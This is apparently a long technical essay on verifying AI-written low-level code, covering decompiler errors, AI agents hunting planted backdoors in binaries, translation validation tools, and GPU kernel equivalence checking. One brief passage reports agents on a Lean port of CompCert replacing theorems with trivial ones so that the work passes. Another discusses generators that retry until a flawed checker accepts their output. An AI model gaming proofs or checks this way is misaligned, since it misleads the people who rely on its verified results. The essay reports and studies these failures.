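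For example, the AI decompiler SK2Decompile made an error in a function that converts a position number into a column x and a row y. The original function divides a grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end, but SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both widths. A grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high has two full bands of 48 cells each and a last band 4 columns wide. Position 100 is 4 cells past the two full bands, and the original function returns x = 2 × 6 + 0 = 12 and y = 7 − 1 = 6. SK2Decompile's version uses 4 in place of 6, so it counts only 64 cells in the first two bands, which leaves 36. It returns x = 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 and y = 7 − 9 = −2, a row that doesn't exist. This version passed all ten supplied tests because none of them reached the last band.

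Ghidra also makes errors, but when it can't identify something, it usually leaves a visible placeholder. Language models tend to replace placeholders with plausible inventions. On 291 functions from public projects, 90% of Ghidra's output compiled after the model LLM4Decompile revised it, up from 75%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. Across all the systems, 53% of the compiled functions with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one.

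This matters most to someone looking for faults. Liu and colleagues also decompiled 287 functions with known security flaws. In 25 of them, LLM4Decompile's version no longer crashed on the input that exposed the flaw. An auditor who read only that version could conclude that the original was safe. DeGPT, which edits Ghidra's output only lightly, changed the code's behaviour much less. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey, calls checks on the meaning of decompiled code underexplored. *Faultless* attempts such a check by comparing a language model's version with an ordinary decompiler's.

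### Looking for backdoors

Some faults are deliberate, and Thompson's attack on compilers showed that a backdoor can exist in a binary without appearing in its source code. In February 2026, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues published *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, which reports the results of a test called BinaryAudit. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, made little effort to disguise them, and compiled the programs. In most tasks, an AI agent had to say whether a binary contained a backdoor and give the address of the function responsible.

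Claude Opus 4.6 did best at the time, finding 49% of the backdoors. The models raised false alarms on 28% of clean binaries. A later table in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also found 49% and raised false alarms on 17% of clean binaries, and a version of GPT-5.2-Codex, which found 46% with no false alarms. These models are all much weaker than Astra, so current ones would probably find more.

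An AI reader can find the relevant machine code and still misjudge it. Grabowski and colleagues changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command contained in a certain network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the instruction that starts the command, but it concluded that this was dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and never checked where the command came from. Whether running a command is a fault depends on what the program is for, and compilation discards the reasons for the code along with the names used in it.

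Analysts can also search for backdoors without reading the code. *ROSA* (2025) runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for signs that one of them has triggered a backdoor. It found all 17 backdoors in its own test collection, taking an hour and a half on average.

If a reader reports a backdoor, somebody can confirm it by sending the right message and watching the command run, but there is no such test for a report that a binary has no backdoor. Suppose one binary in 10,000 contains a backdoor, and a reader with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates examines a million binaries. It finds 49 of the 100 backdoors and raises about 170,000 false alarms. Among the binaries it passes as clean, about one in 16,000 still has a backdoor, which is not much better than the original one in 10,000.

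A reader that found 99% of backdoors would bring this down to about one in a million, which would be valuable. But an error rate measured on planted backdoors applies only to backdoors like those. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adjust their malware until public models miss it. Nobody knows how many innocent mistakes AI-written code contains before it is checked.

To show that a binary has no fault of a given kind, a reader needs an argument that covers every instruction and every input, like the one about `count_old`. Astra may well be able to find such arguments for much larger programs. If it writes them in a form that a proof checker accepts, the people relying on the binary no longer have to trust Astra's reading of it.

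## How can a single translation be checked when the translator is not trusted?

Developers who change a proved compiler have to redo part of its proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued that this discourages improvements, and proposed checking each translation instead. After every run of the compiler, a separate program, the validator, compares the output with the input. If the output is correct, the validator writes a proof for a small proof checker to confirm. If not, it produces a counterexample, a case in which the input and output programs behave differently.

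Pnueli and his co-authors had in mind a compiler that translated the control language Signal into C, but a validator needs only the source program and its translation.

### Why the author of the code does not matter

Let gen be any procedure that takes a source program S and returns a candidate translation T. Let check be a procedure that answers yes or no about a pair of programs. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong translation:

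for all S and T, if check(S, T) = yes, then T refines S

The two can be combined into a new translator:

```
safe(S):
    T = gen(S)
    if check(S, T) = yes, return T
    otherwise, report an error
```

The theorem is

for all S and T, if safe(S) = T, then T refines S

The procedure safe returns T only if check(S, T) = yes, and by soundness T then refines S. This proof does not depend on how gen works. The theorem has the same form as Leroy's definition of a verified compiler, so safe meets that definition even if gen is a language model that is usually wrong.

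A sound checker also makes retries harmless. If a set of tests misses one wrong program in a hundred, a generator that produces a thousand different wrong programs will get about ten of them past the tests. A sound checker accepts none of them, so `safe` could call `gen` any number of times and return the first candidate that passes.

Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker that always finishes must reject some correct translations. If the source program also has an ordinary compiler, the user can run the compiler's version instead and lose only speed.

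Superoptimisers, which search for the fastest possible code for a short function, used this arrangement before language models did. STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken presented in 2013, makes random changes to x86 code. It runs each version on test inputs to discard most of the wrong ones, then uses a solver to check the promising ones that remain. The random changes are nearly always wrong, but this only lengthens the search.

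### One check from start to finish

This C function computes the average of two unsigned 32-bit numbers, rounded down:

`unsigned mid(unsigned a, unsigned b) { return (a + b) / 2; }`

Suppose a generator proposes to replace the calculation with

`(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`

`a & b` has a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1, and `a ^ b` has a 1 wherever exactly one of them does. `>> 1` shifts the bits one place to the right, which halves the number and rounds down. For a = 6 and b = 3, or 110 and 011 in binary, `a & b` is 010 and `a ^ b` is 101, which becomes 010 after the shift. The candidate therefore gives 2 + 2 = 4, the same result as the source.

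To check every input, a validator can give an SMT solver this query, in the solvers' standard language:

```
(declare-const a (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const b (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (distinct
  (bvudiv (bvadd a b) #x00000002)
  (bvadd (bvand a b) (bvlshr (bvxor a b) #x00000001))))
(check-sat)
```

The first two lines declare a and b as unknown 32-bit numbers. The `assert` requires the source's result (the line with `bvudiv`, unsigned division) to differ from the candidate's result (the line below it). The last line tells the solver to check whether any a and b make that true. Solvers commonly do this by turning the arithmetic into a circuit of simple logic gates with 64 unknown input bits, then searching for bits that make the two results differ.

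The answer is `sat`, meaning that such numbers exist. One example is a = b = 2³¹. In the source, a + b is 2³², which wraps around to 0, and half of 0 is 0. In the candidate, `a & b` is 2³¹ and `a ^ b` is 0, so the result is 2³¹.

A little arithmetic shows exactly when the two differ. When we add two binary numbers, a position where both have a 1 counts twice, and a position where only one has a 1 counts once. So, before any wrapping,

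a + b = 2 × (a & b) + (a ^ b)

Halving both sides and rounding down gives the candidate's formula, so the candidate always returns the true average. The source also does so when a + b is below 2³². When a + b is 2³² or more, the sum wraps and loses 2³², so the source's result is too small by 2³¹.

Most programmers would prefer the candidate. A validator must still reject it, because the C standard defines what the source returns in these cases and some caller may rely on it. If the programmer knows that both inputs are always below 2³¹, two more lines add that assumption:

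```
(assert (bvult a #x80000000))
(assert (bvult b #x80000000))
```

The sum is now at most 2³² − 2 and cannot wrap, so the solver returns `unsat`, which means that no inputs in this range give different results. The candidate is correct under this assumption, and somebody has to make sure that every caller meets it.

Deciding whether two programs without loops agree on every input is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method quickly rules out counterexamples in every case. In practice, solvers usually handle additions, shifts and bitwise operations quickly, but multiplications and divisions of unknown numbers can take a very long time.

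### Loops

For programs with loops, a validator can use simulation, as CompCert's proofs do, but for a single pair of programs. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for GCC that works this way. It pairs up points in the two programs and finds invariants, which here are equations that hold whenever the programs reach a pair of points together.

The function `count_old`, which counts the files older than 90 days in a record of 64, shows how this works. The source steps through the array with an index i and counts in `n`, while the machine code advances the address in `rdi` until it equals `rdx` and counts in `eax`. The points to match are the comparison with 90 in the source and the instruction at address 09 in the machine code. If f is the address of the record, the invariant is

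rdi = f + 4i, rdx = f + 256, eax = n, and i is between 0 and 63

together with the condition that memory has the same contents in both programs. The validator has three things to check:

1. **Entry.** When both programs first reach the matching points, i and n are 0. The machine code has set `eax` to 0 and `rdx` to f + 256, and `rdi` is still f, so the invariant holds.
2. **Another round.** If the invariant holds, both programs compare the same number with 90, so either both add one to their count or neither does. Then i rises by 1 and `rdi` by 4. If the loop continues, the invariant holds again.
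3. **Exit.** The source stops when i reaches 64, and the machine code stops when `rdi` reaches f + 256. Since rdi = f + 4i, this happens after the same round, and both return the same count.

None of these checks contains a loop, so a solver can handle each one. By induction, they cover the whole run, even for an array of a million elements.

Finding the invariant is the difficult part. In Necula's main example, the source computes g × i + 3 in every iteration of the loop, while the optimised version keeps the result in a register, r2, and adds g each time. The invariant has to include the equation g × i + 3 = r2. To confirm that the equation still holds after another iteration, the validator needs the rule that g × (i + 1) equals g × i + g. Necula concluded that a validator needs much the same algebraic rules as the compiler it checks.

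Validators can avoid invariants by unrolling each loop, which means copying its body a fixed number of times and examining only runs that finish within that number of rounds. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used validator that does this for LLVM's IR. Unrolling needs no ingenuity, but it misses errors that appear only in later rounds. With a limit of 32 rounds, a validator would not examine any complete run of `count_old`. Some optimisations also need a higher limit. If a compiler combines 32 rounds of the source loop into one, the validator has to unroll the source 64 times to cover two rounds of the result.

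To find out how much Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues ran it on 36 LLVM bugs that other people had reported. It found 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved a loop with about 65,000 iterations, and another involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support. It missed the other five because it treated function calls as never changing the caller's local variables, which is wrong if the function has received their address.

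### Undefined behaviour and memory

The rejected average function would pass if the source's addition were marked `nuw` ("no unsigned wrap"), which is how LLVM's IR states that an addition never overflows. If an addition with this mark overflows anyway, the result is poison, a special value that spreads to almost everything the program computes from it and that an optimiser may replace with any value. With this mark in the source, the candidate would refine it without any assumption about the inputs, because whenever a + b reached 2³², the source's result would be poison and the candidate could return anything.

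For each input, Alive2 therefore distinguishes three cases:

| What the source does | What the target may do |
|---|---|
| Performs an operation with undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return any value, but not perform an undefined operation |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return only that value |

A bug described in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) shows why poison needs its own rule. The code being compiled replaces one byte in a 16-byte block of memory, at a position computed while the program runs. If the position is 16 or more, the IR makes the block's new contents poison. Those 16 bytes may then hold anything, but the rest of memory must stay unchanged. LLVM's ARM back end, which produces ARM machine code, translated this into a single instruction that wrote the byte at the block's address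 plus the position. With a position of 1,000, it would overwrite unrelated data, which an attacker might be able to exploit. After Berger and colleagues reported the bug, LLVM's developers added an instruction that reduces the position modulo 16. A test would have revealed the bug only if it used an invalid position and checked for damage elsewhere in memory.

Memory is also the main reason validators run out of time. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that a validator with no information about a pointer must assume it could refer to any object in memory, which multiplies the cases to check.

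LLVM's IR limits what a pointer can reach by treating it as an object plus a distance from the object's start, and a program may not use a pointer into one object to reach another. In machine code a pointer is only a number, which can reach any address. When Berger and colleagues extended the validator Alive2 to handle such pointers, it sometimes failed on functions with only two memory operations. They made it faster by using facts from the source. For example, if the source is certain to write through a pointer p, the validator can assume that p refers to valid memory, because otherwise the source's behaviour would be undefined and any translation would be correct.

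### Validators on real compilers

Necula tested the GCC validator while compiling GCC itself and the Linux kernel, more than 8,500 functions in total. The validator had about 10,500 lines of code, roughly as many as one GCC pass. Across the four optimisations with reported results for GCC, it failed to prove 0.01% to 3.5% of the conditions it generated, and checking a pass took about four times as long as running it. Necula considered false alarms the biggest obstacle to practical use because a person has to investigate each one. For a 100-line program affected by a known loop-unrolling bug, the validator reported the bug and three false alarms.

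Alive2's developers tried hard to avoid false alarms, and LLVM's developers use the tool routinely. Lopes and colleagues first ran it on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests. It reported 121 failures, 15 of them due to Alive2's own bugs or to tests that were meant to fail. The team reported 47 new bugs to LLVM. The tests had been passing because they compared the optimiser's output with text that a developer had judged, sometimes wrongly, to be correct.

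For some failures, it was unclear what was at fault. The IR has an instruction called `select`, which picks one of two values, and LLVM's manual was vague about what happens if one of them is poison. At least five answers were possible, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. A translation can't be judged right or wrong until the semantics is settled, so Lopes and colleagues helped LLVM's developers rewrite parts of the manual.

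On complete programs, Alive2 could neither prove nor refute most of the optimiser's changes. When LLVM compiled five programs, including the database SQLite and the compression tools gzip and bzip2, its optimiser changed functions about 24,000 times. Alive2 proved 5,364 of these changes correct and refuted 84. It ran out of time or memory on 5,934, and another 12,840 used features it did not yet support.

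Alive2 compares IR with IR, so it does not cover the step to machine code. Berger and colleagues built arm-tv to check that step. It takes the ARM assembly that LLVM produced for a function and rewrites each instruction as IR with the same effect, using ARM's official machine-readable description of its processors. LLVM's optimiser simplifies the result, and Alive2 checks whether it refines the original IR. The simplification matters because a function that only divides one number by another became 313 IR instructions. But a bug in the optimiser could hide an error in the assembly.

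Berger and colleagues used arm-tv to find 45 previously unknown bugs in which LLVM silently produced wrong ARM code. With a limit of ten minutes per function, arm-tv timed out on 3.1% of the roughly 233,000 functions from LLVM's tests. It timed out on 40% of about 88,000 functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of real programs, mostly because those functions are larger and use more pointers. *Translation validation for LLVM's RISC-V Backend* (Briles and Regehr, 2025) extends the approach to RISC-V processors.

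### Making the checker trustworthy

The theorem about `safe` requires a sound checker, and most validators are not sound. Alive2 ignores later iterations of a loop and depends on the SMT solver Z3. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that made Z3 give wrong answers. A generator that retries until its output passes is more likely than a compiler to hit such a bug, and training a model to pass the checker would increase that likelihood.

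Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Xavier Leroy dealt with this by proving validators correct. They began in 2008 with instruction scheduling, the kind of reordering that Astra later added to CompCert. Their validator uses symbolic execution, running the original and the reordered code on variables instead of numbers. For example, `a := x + 1` and `b := y * 2` produce a = x + 1 and b = y × 2 in either order. Tristan and Leroy proved in Rocq that if the symbolic results match, the reordered code behaves like the original. The scheduler can therefore choose an order by any method and needs no proof itself. They later built validators, also proved correct, for optimisations that move calculations out of loops or overlap successive rounds of a loop.

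A validator can also produce a proof for an existing proof checker to confirm, as Pnueli and colleagues had suggested. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) changed LLVM's optimiser to produce a proof along with its output. A checker they had proved correct in Rocq then checks the proof. They found four new bugs in LLVM this way.

The best-known use of translation validation on a complete program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 researchers finished a proof that its C code meets its specification, but the kernel's users compile that code with GCC, so the proof did not cover the binary. *Language-Parametric Compiler Validation with Application to LLVM* (2021) points out that the seL4 project had to create its own method to cover it. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein presented this method in 2013. One tool translates the kernel's ARM machine code into mathematical functions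 and proves in HOL4 that they describe what the code does. Another tool compares these functions with the semantics of the C code, using SMT solvers, with invariants to handle loops. Together with the 2009 proof, this connects the specification to the binary without relying on GCC, the assembler or the linker.

The seL4 project had only one program to validate, written in a restricted style of C, so its developers could adapt the program and the tools to each other. People who want to check whatever code a model writes next can't do that.

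### Why compilers are easier to check

Most compiler passes leave a program's structure largely intact, so a validator can match the loops and branches of the output with those of the input. *VOC* (Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues, 2003) uses simulation to check optimisations that preserve this structure, but needs special rules for those that rearrange it, for example by swapping an inner loop with an outer one.

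A validator can also use information from the compiler. GCC gives each instruction in its IR a serial number and keeps that number when it moves or slightly changes the instruction. Necula's validator used these numbers to match the two versions. Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) propose that the compiler should supply the entire relation between the two programs, which they call a witness, so that the validator doesn't have to infer it. The compiler already has the information about which change it made and why that change is allowed. The witness need not be trusted, because a wrong one will fail the validator's checks.

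A language model provides no serial numbers, and it may not keep the structure. Claude Opus 4, for example, replaced a loop that counted the 1s in a number with the single instruction `popcnt`. A validator that tries to match loops has nothing to match, but a suitable invariant still proves the two equal:

1s counted so far + 1s in the bits not yet examined = 1s in the original number

This is true at the start, when the loop has counted nothing, and it stays true as the loop examines each bit. At the end no bits are left, so the count equals the result of `popcnt`. The proof is short, but it depends on understanding what the loop is for.

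Language models could supply the hints that compilers supply, since they are often good at this. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, tested the idea on 148 changes to IR code, taken or adapted from LLVM's development. Their system, Trivet, first uses ordinary code to state the refinement theorem in Lean and prove the routine cases about undefined behaviour. GPT-5.5 then tries to prove the rest and, in parallel, looks for a counterexample. Lean checks the proof or the counterexample. Trivet proved all 74 correct changes and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones.

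One of the correct changes shows what the model contributes. The source divides n by a, and then counts how often it can subtract b from the result. The target does all of this with one division, n / (a × b). GPT-5.5 found the invariant

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋

where x is what remains, q is the number of subtractions so far, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It says that the subtractions already done plus those still to come equal the target's answer. Alive2 could have checked this only for a limited number of subtractions.

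Trivet also proved statements without loops that Alive2 failed to prove. For example, if x and y are unsigned numbers and y is not zero, then dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again can't give more than x. This follows directly from the definition of division, but Alive2's solver has to reason about the individual bits of a divider and a multiplier. For 32-bit numbers, it had no answer after two hours, while Trivet proved the statement in less than six minutes.

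Of the 30 correct changes with fixed word sizes and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 and Trivet proved all 30. But Liao and colleagues had chosen half of these because Alive2 could not solve them quickly. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first. Trivet does not yet handle memory or floating-point numbers, and it supports only simple loops that the target replaces with loop-free code.

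### Validating what models write

The changes in Trivet's test did not come from a language model. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) applied translation validation to a model's output. GPT-6 Sol translated 519 C programs into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The programs average 13 lines, and most implement small algorithms.

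C and Rust have no common semantics, so Kim and colleagues compile both programs to LLVM's IR and compare the results. Their tool, R2C2, generates a Rocq theorem that the Rust program refines the C program. An AI agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol then has to prove the theorem or find a counterexample. The agent needs invariants that relate different ways of storing data. For instance, a C array may correspond to a Rust `Vec`, which also records its length. R2C2 relates the two by treating each as a list of values.

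Kim and colleagues ran two earlier tools on the same translations. VERT tests the translations on random inputs and then checks them for a limited number of loop iterations. RustAssure compares the programs by symbolic execution.

| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

R2C2 proved 94% of the translations correct for all permitted inputs and any number of loop iterations. The other two tools cover only some of a translation's possible runs before accepting it. VERT also wrongly reported a difference for 120 of the translations that R2C2 had proved correct.

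Three of R2C2's 26 counterexamples were real errors. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit `int`. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, and the program processes three characters and stops. The Rust version gets the same wrong length but goes through the whole string, runs past the end of its array and aborts. Few testers would try a four-gigabyte string. In the other two, the C program returns a null pointer if the computer is out of memory, while the Rust program aborts. Kim and colleagues note that some users would accept this difference.

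The other 23 were false alarms, caused by comparing IR instead of source code. In most of them, the C program overflows a signed integer, which is undefined in C, so any translation is correct. But Clang had turned the addition into an IR instruction that wraps around, which gives the overflow a definite result that the Rust program did not reproduce.

Checking a translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Half of the checks cost less than $1.09, but one program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. These costs are high for programs of this size, though far lower than what an expert would charge for the same proofs.

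Agents working on the Lean port of CompCert replaced some theorems with trivial ones. R2C2 makes this harder, because ordinary code generates the final theorem and the proving agent is not allowed to change it. But a model decides how the C function's arguments correspond to the Rust function's, and the researchers chose by hand which inputs to allow. Both choices are part of the theorem's statement, so a user would have to read them.

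The proofs also cover only the IR. Clang and the Rust compiler must still be trusted, and R2C2 switches off some of their optimisations, such as loop unrolling, to keep the two programs similar. A user might think the proofs cover the machine code that developers get when they compile the Rust program with full optimisation, but they do not.

Models that write assembly leave no such compiler step to trust, but researchers have mostly judged their output by running it. Fang and colleagues, for example, had models translate LLVM IR into both x86 and ARM assembly, and their method raised the share of ARM programs that passed the tests from 36% to 58%. The tools for a stronger check largely exist, since arm-tv already compares IR with ARM assembly, and most of its work does not depend on LLVM having written that assembly. But the programs Fang and colleagues tested consist mainly of loops over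 arrays, so unrolling would cover only part of their behaviour. Proving the rest would need invariants like those that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found.

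## What happens when a formal checker judges GPU code written by AI?

Much of the work on formally checking AI-written low-level code concerns graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A few kinds of kernel, such as matrix multiplication, do nearly all the computation in a large language model, so companies have good reason to want faster ones. Most of these kernels go through the same steps whatever numbers they receive, which makes them easier to check than ordinary software.

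### Doing without the Triton compiler

Many programmers write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language whose compiler translates them into PTX. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra do this translation instead. NVIDIA's software still turned the PTX into machine code.

Astra had to keep the input sizes, the number of threads and the GPU model for which the original kernel was set up. Under those conditions, a PTX program P is a correct translation of a Triton kernel K if it assembles, accepts the same arguments, has no memory errors or data races (where the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first), and satisfies

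for every permitted input x, ⟦P⟧(x) ≈ ⟦K⟧(x)

The sign ≈ allows differences within a fixed tolerance, because a faster kernel usually rounds its numbers differently. Astra and the software around it then work in a loop:

1. Astra writes a first version in PTX.
2. Ordinary software assembles it, looks for memory errors, compares its results with Triton's on random inputs, and measures its speed. Some of the inputs are meant to provoke overflow or a loss of precision.
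3. Astra studies the results, works out what is slowing the kernel down, and plans a change.
4. Several subagents carry out the plan independently. The best version that passes step 2 starts the next round, until the budget runs out.

The team tried this on twelve common kernels, each on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and on ten kernels from recent research papers. Astra's code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the Triton versions, which the team had first tuned for each GPU. Simple kernels ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. Convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, ran 1.17 to 2.23 times as fast as in Triton. The slowest result relative to Triton was a 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, an older GPU.

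The largest gain was on BitDelta, a method for compressing fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). For each weight, BitDelta stores only whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the original value, using a single bit b that stands for +1 or −1. Triton's code computes 2b − 1 and converts the result to a floating-point number. Astra's code puts the bit into the sign position of the floating-point number 1, handling two weights with one instruction.

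Searching for a simple kernel generally cost less than $1.50 in model fees, and searching for a convolution or matrix multiplication cost about $5 to $12. The Triton compiler takes only milliseconds, but a company pays for the search once and may then run the kernel for months. Results also vary between searches, with speedups ranging from 1.71 to 2.23 times in five attempts at one convolution.

Models older than Astra did not match the Triton compiler on 16-bit matrix multiplication. With the same budget, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97 times Triton's speed, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each reached 0.87 times. GPT-5.6 Luna produced no acceptable kernel.

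To test whether Astra was relying on well-known kernels memorised from its training data, the team generated random Triton programs of about 150 lines that computed nothing recognisable. Astra translated every one correctly. The team also wrote three misleading programs: a matrix multiplication that subtracts each product instead of adding it, an attention kernel with an altered scaling factor, and a kernel named ReLU whose comments specified a different function, GELU. Each time, Astra translated what the code did, regardless of its name, comments or resemblance to a familiar kernel.

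### How Volta compares two kernels

All the speeds above are for kernels that had passed tests. For proofs, Costa and colleagues used Volta, a checker that tries to prove that two PTX programs compute the same function. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes Volta as the first checker of its kind for GPUs.

Their example is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With only two numbers, x0 and x1, a simple version uses two threads and a shared array called `buf`:

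| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| `buf[0] = exp(x0)` | `buf[1] = exp(x1)` |
| wait for all threads | wait for all threads |
| `y0 = buf[0] / (buf[0] + buf[1])` | `y1 = buf[1] / (buf[0] + buf[1])` |

Volta uses symbolic execution, so x0 and x1 stay variables. It runs thread 0 until that thread has to wait, then thread 1, and so on. It also records which threads have read or written each memory location since they last waited for each other. Without the waiting step, thread 0 could read `buf[1]` before thread 1 had written it, and Volta would report a data race. If every remaining thread is waiting and none can continue, Volta reports a deadlock.

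A GPU can interleave its threads in far more orders than anyone could try. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock in whichever order it uses, every other order gives the same result, so trying one order is enough. They checked the central step of the proof in Agda, a proof assistant.

At the end, Volta has an expression for each output. For the simple version,

y0 = e^(x0) / (e^(x0) + e^(x1))

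Faster versions first subtract the larger of the two inputs, M, which gives

y0 = e^(x0 − M) / (e^(x0 − M) + e^(x1 − M))

Volta can compare the two fractions by multiplying each numerator by the other fraction's denominator. Both products expand to e^(2·x0 − M) + e^(x0 + x1 − M), so the fractions are equal for all inputs.

Expanding and cancelling always settles the question for a large class of expressions. Driscoll and colleagues proved this for sums of the form

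p1·e^(h1) + p2·e^(h2) + … + pm·e^(hm)

where the p's and h's are polynomials and no two h's differ only by a constant. Such a sum is zero for every input only if all the p's are zero. With a single variable x, the reason is short. Divide the sum by whichever exponential grows fastest. As x increases, all the other terms shrink to nothing, so the polynomial that remains must approach zero too, and only the zero polynomial does that. The same argument then applies to the terms that are left. If anything remains after Volta has cancelled what it can, the two kernels therefore really do differ. The SMT solver Z3 gave up on three FlashAttention kernels, which compute softmax as part of a language model's attention step. Volta proved each of them in less than three minutes.

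Volta needs no loop invariants, because it accepts only kernels whose input sizes are fixed and whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data. Every loop then has a known number of iterations, and Volta can run all of them. It also compares only one thread block (a group of threads that share fast memory) from each kernel, and assumes the other blocks behave the same way.

Within these limits, it can check AI-written code. It proved three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code and a convolution that a model had optimised over 13 rounds. While checking the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues noticed that 64 threads could read from an array of 48 elements without a crash or any other visible effect on the GPUs they tried. NVIDIA's own checking tool could miss this, and the same code might fail on a future GPU.

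### Real numbers instead of floating-point numbers

The algebra above treats e^(x0) as an exact real number, but a GPU calculates with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Fast kernels split long sums among threads, so they add the numbers in a different order from the original. A checker that required identical bits would reject nearly all of these kernels.

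Working with real numbers also exposes errors that tests can't distinguish from rounding. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports one in FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels. The faulty kernel should recover a variance v from a stored number r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel computes 1/r² + ε. If v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, it returns 1.00002. Tests have to tolerate errors of this size because rounding causes them in correct kernels too. A symbolic checker uses exact arithmetic, so it reports the 2ε difference between the formulas.

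But two kernels can be equal over the real numbers and still behave very differently on a GPU. Suppose x0 and x1 are both 100 in the softmax example. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so e¹⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, overflows to infinity. The simple version then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"), while the version that subtracts M correctly returns one half. Volta reports the two as equivalent, although avoiding this overflow is a main reason for subtracting M. In Costa and colleagues' loop, a kernel must also pass random tests, which can catch some of these errors.

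In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) used Lean to prove statements about 32-bit floating-point numbers rather than real numbers. Claude Opus 5 eventually wrote a matching kernel for all 30 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra did for 18. One of Opus's early versions returned −0 where the original returns +0. GPT-5.6 Terra failed at softmax in all five attempts because the maximum function it chose ignores a NaN that the original passes on. Both kernels would have been correct over the real numbers.

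These proofs are so precise that the order of additions is part of the specification, so a kernel that splits a sum differently would fail. Browne and colleagues did not aim for fast kernels. They treat functions such as the exponential as unknown, and assume that both programs use the same one. Their Lean proofs describe a version of the kernel that runs one step at a time, so a separate tool must rule out data races. Opus's kernels passed both checks on 22 of the 30 tasks.

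### What proof did to Astra's speed

Costa and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the original Volta in the loop. A kernel now had to pass the tests and also be proved equivalent to the Triton version. If it used something that Volta didn't support, Astra received a message naming the feature and rewrote the kernel. The speeds below are for 16-bit numbers on the B200, the newest GPU they used, relative to Triton:

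| Kernel | Passed the tests | Also proved by the original Volta |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| FlashAttention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Convolution | 1.35 | 0.77 |

The first two kernels lost no speed, but matrix multiplication became more than four times slower. Recent GPUs get much of their speed from Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices, and from copying data in the background while other work continues. The original Volta supported older Tensor Core instructions, but not background copies or the Tensor Core instructions introduced with the last two GPU generations. Astra could therefore get a kernel approved only by avoiding the features that make a B200 fast.

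The team then extended Volta to cover most of what Astra used when unrestricted. For example, the extended Volta treats the source and destination of a background copy as in use from the instruction that starts the copy until one that waits for it to finish, and counts any conflicting access in between as an error. It could prove Astra's unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels, including matrix multiplication, and for six of the ten recent ones, including FlashAttention.

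Astra could already write a matrix multiplication slightly faster than Triton's, but the original Volta couldn't check it. The speed of proved code depended on how much of the processor the checker covered, so it could increase without any improvement in the model or its code.

But the part of Volta that users have to trust grew from 42,000 lines to 60,000. Each new instruction needs a description of its effects, and a mistake in one could make the checker accept an incorrect kernel. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their extension is sound, so the theorem about combining an untrusted generator with a sound checker doesn't yet apply to it, and the faster kernels have a weaker guarantee than the slow ones.

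Three kinds of code remain out of reach even for the extended version:

- **Atomic operations** let many threads update the same location, for example by adding to a common total. Checking them would mean considering every order in which the updates could happen.
- **Input-dependent control flow** occurs when a kernel uses one formula for small numbers and another for large ones. Volta can't choose a branch while the input is still a variable.
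- **Bit-level tricks** use the way a processor stores a floating-point number. Read as integers, the bit patterns of positive floating-point numbers are in the same order as the numbers themselves, so Astra can find a maximum with a fast integer instruction after adjusting the negative ones. To Volta, a value is a real number and has no bits.

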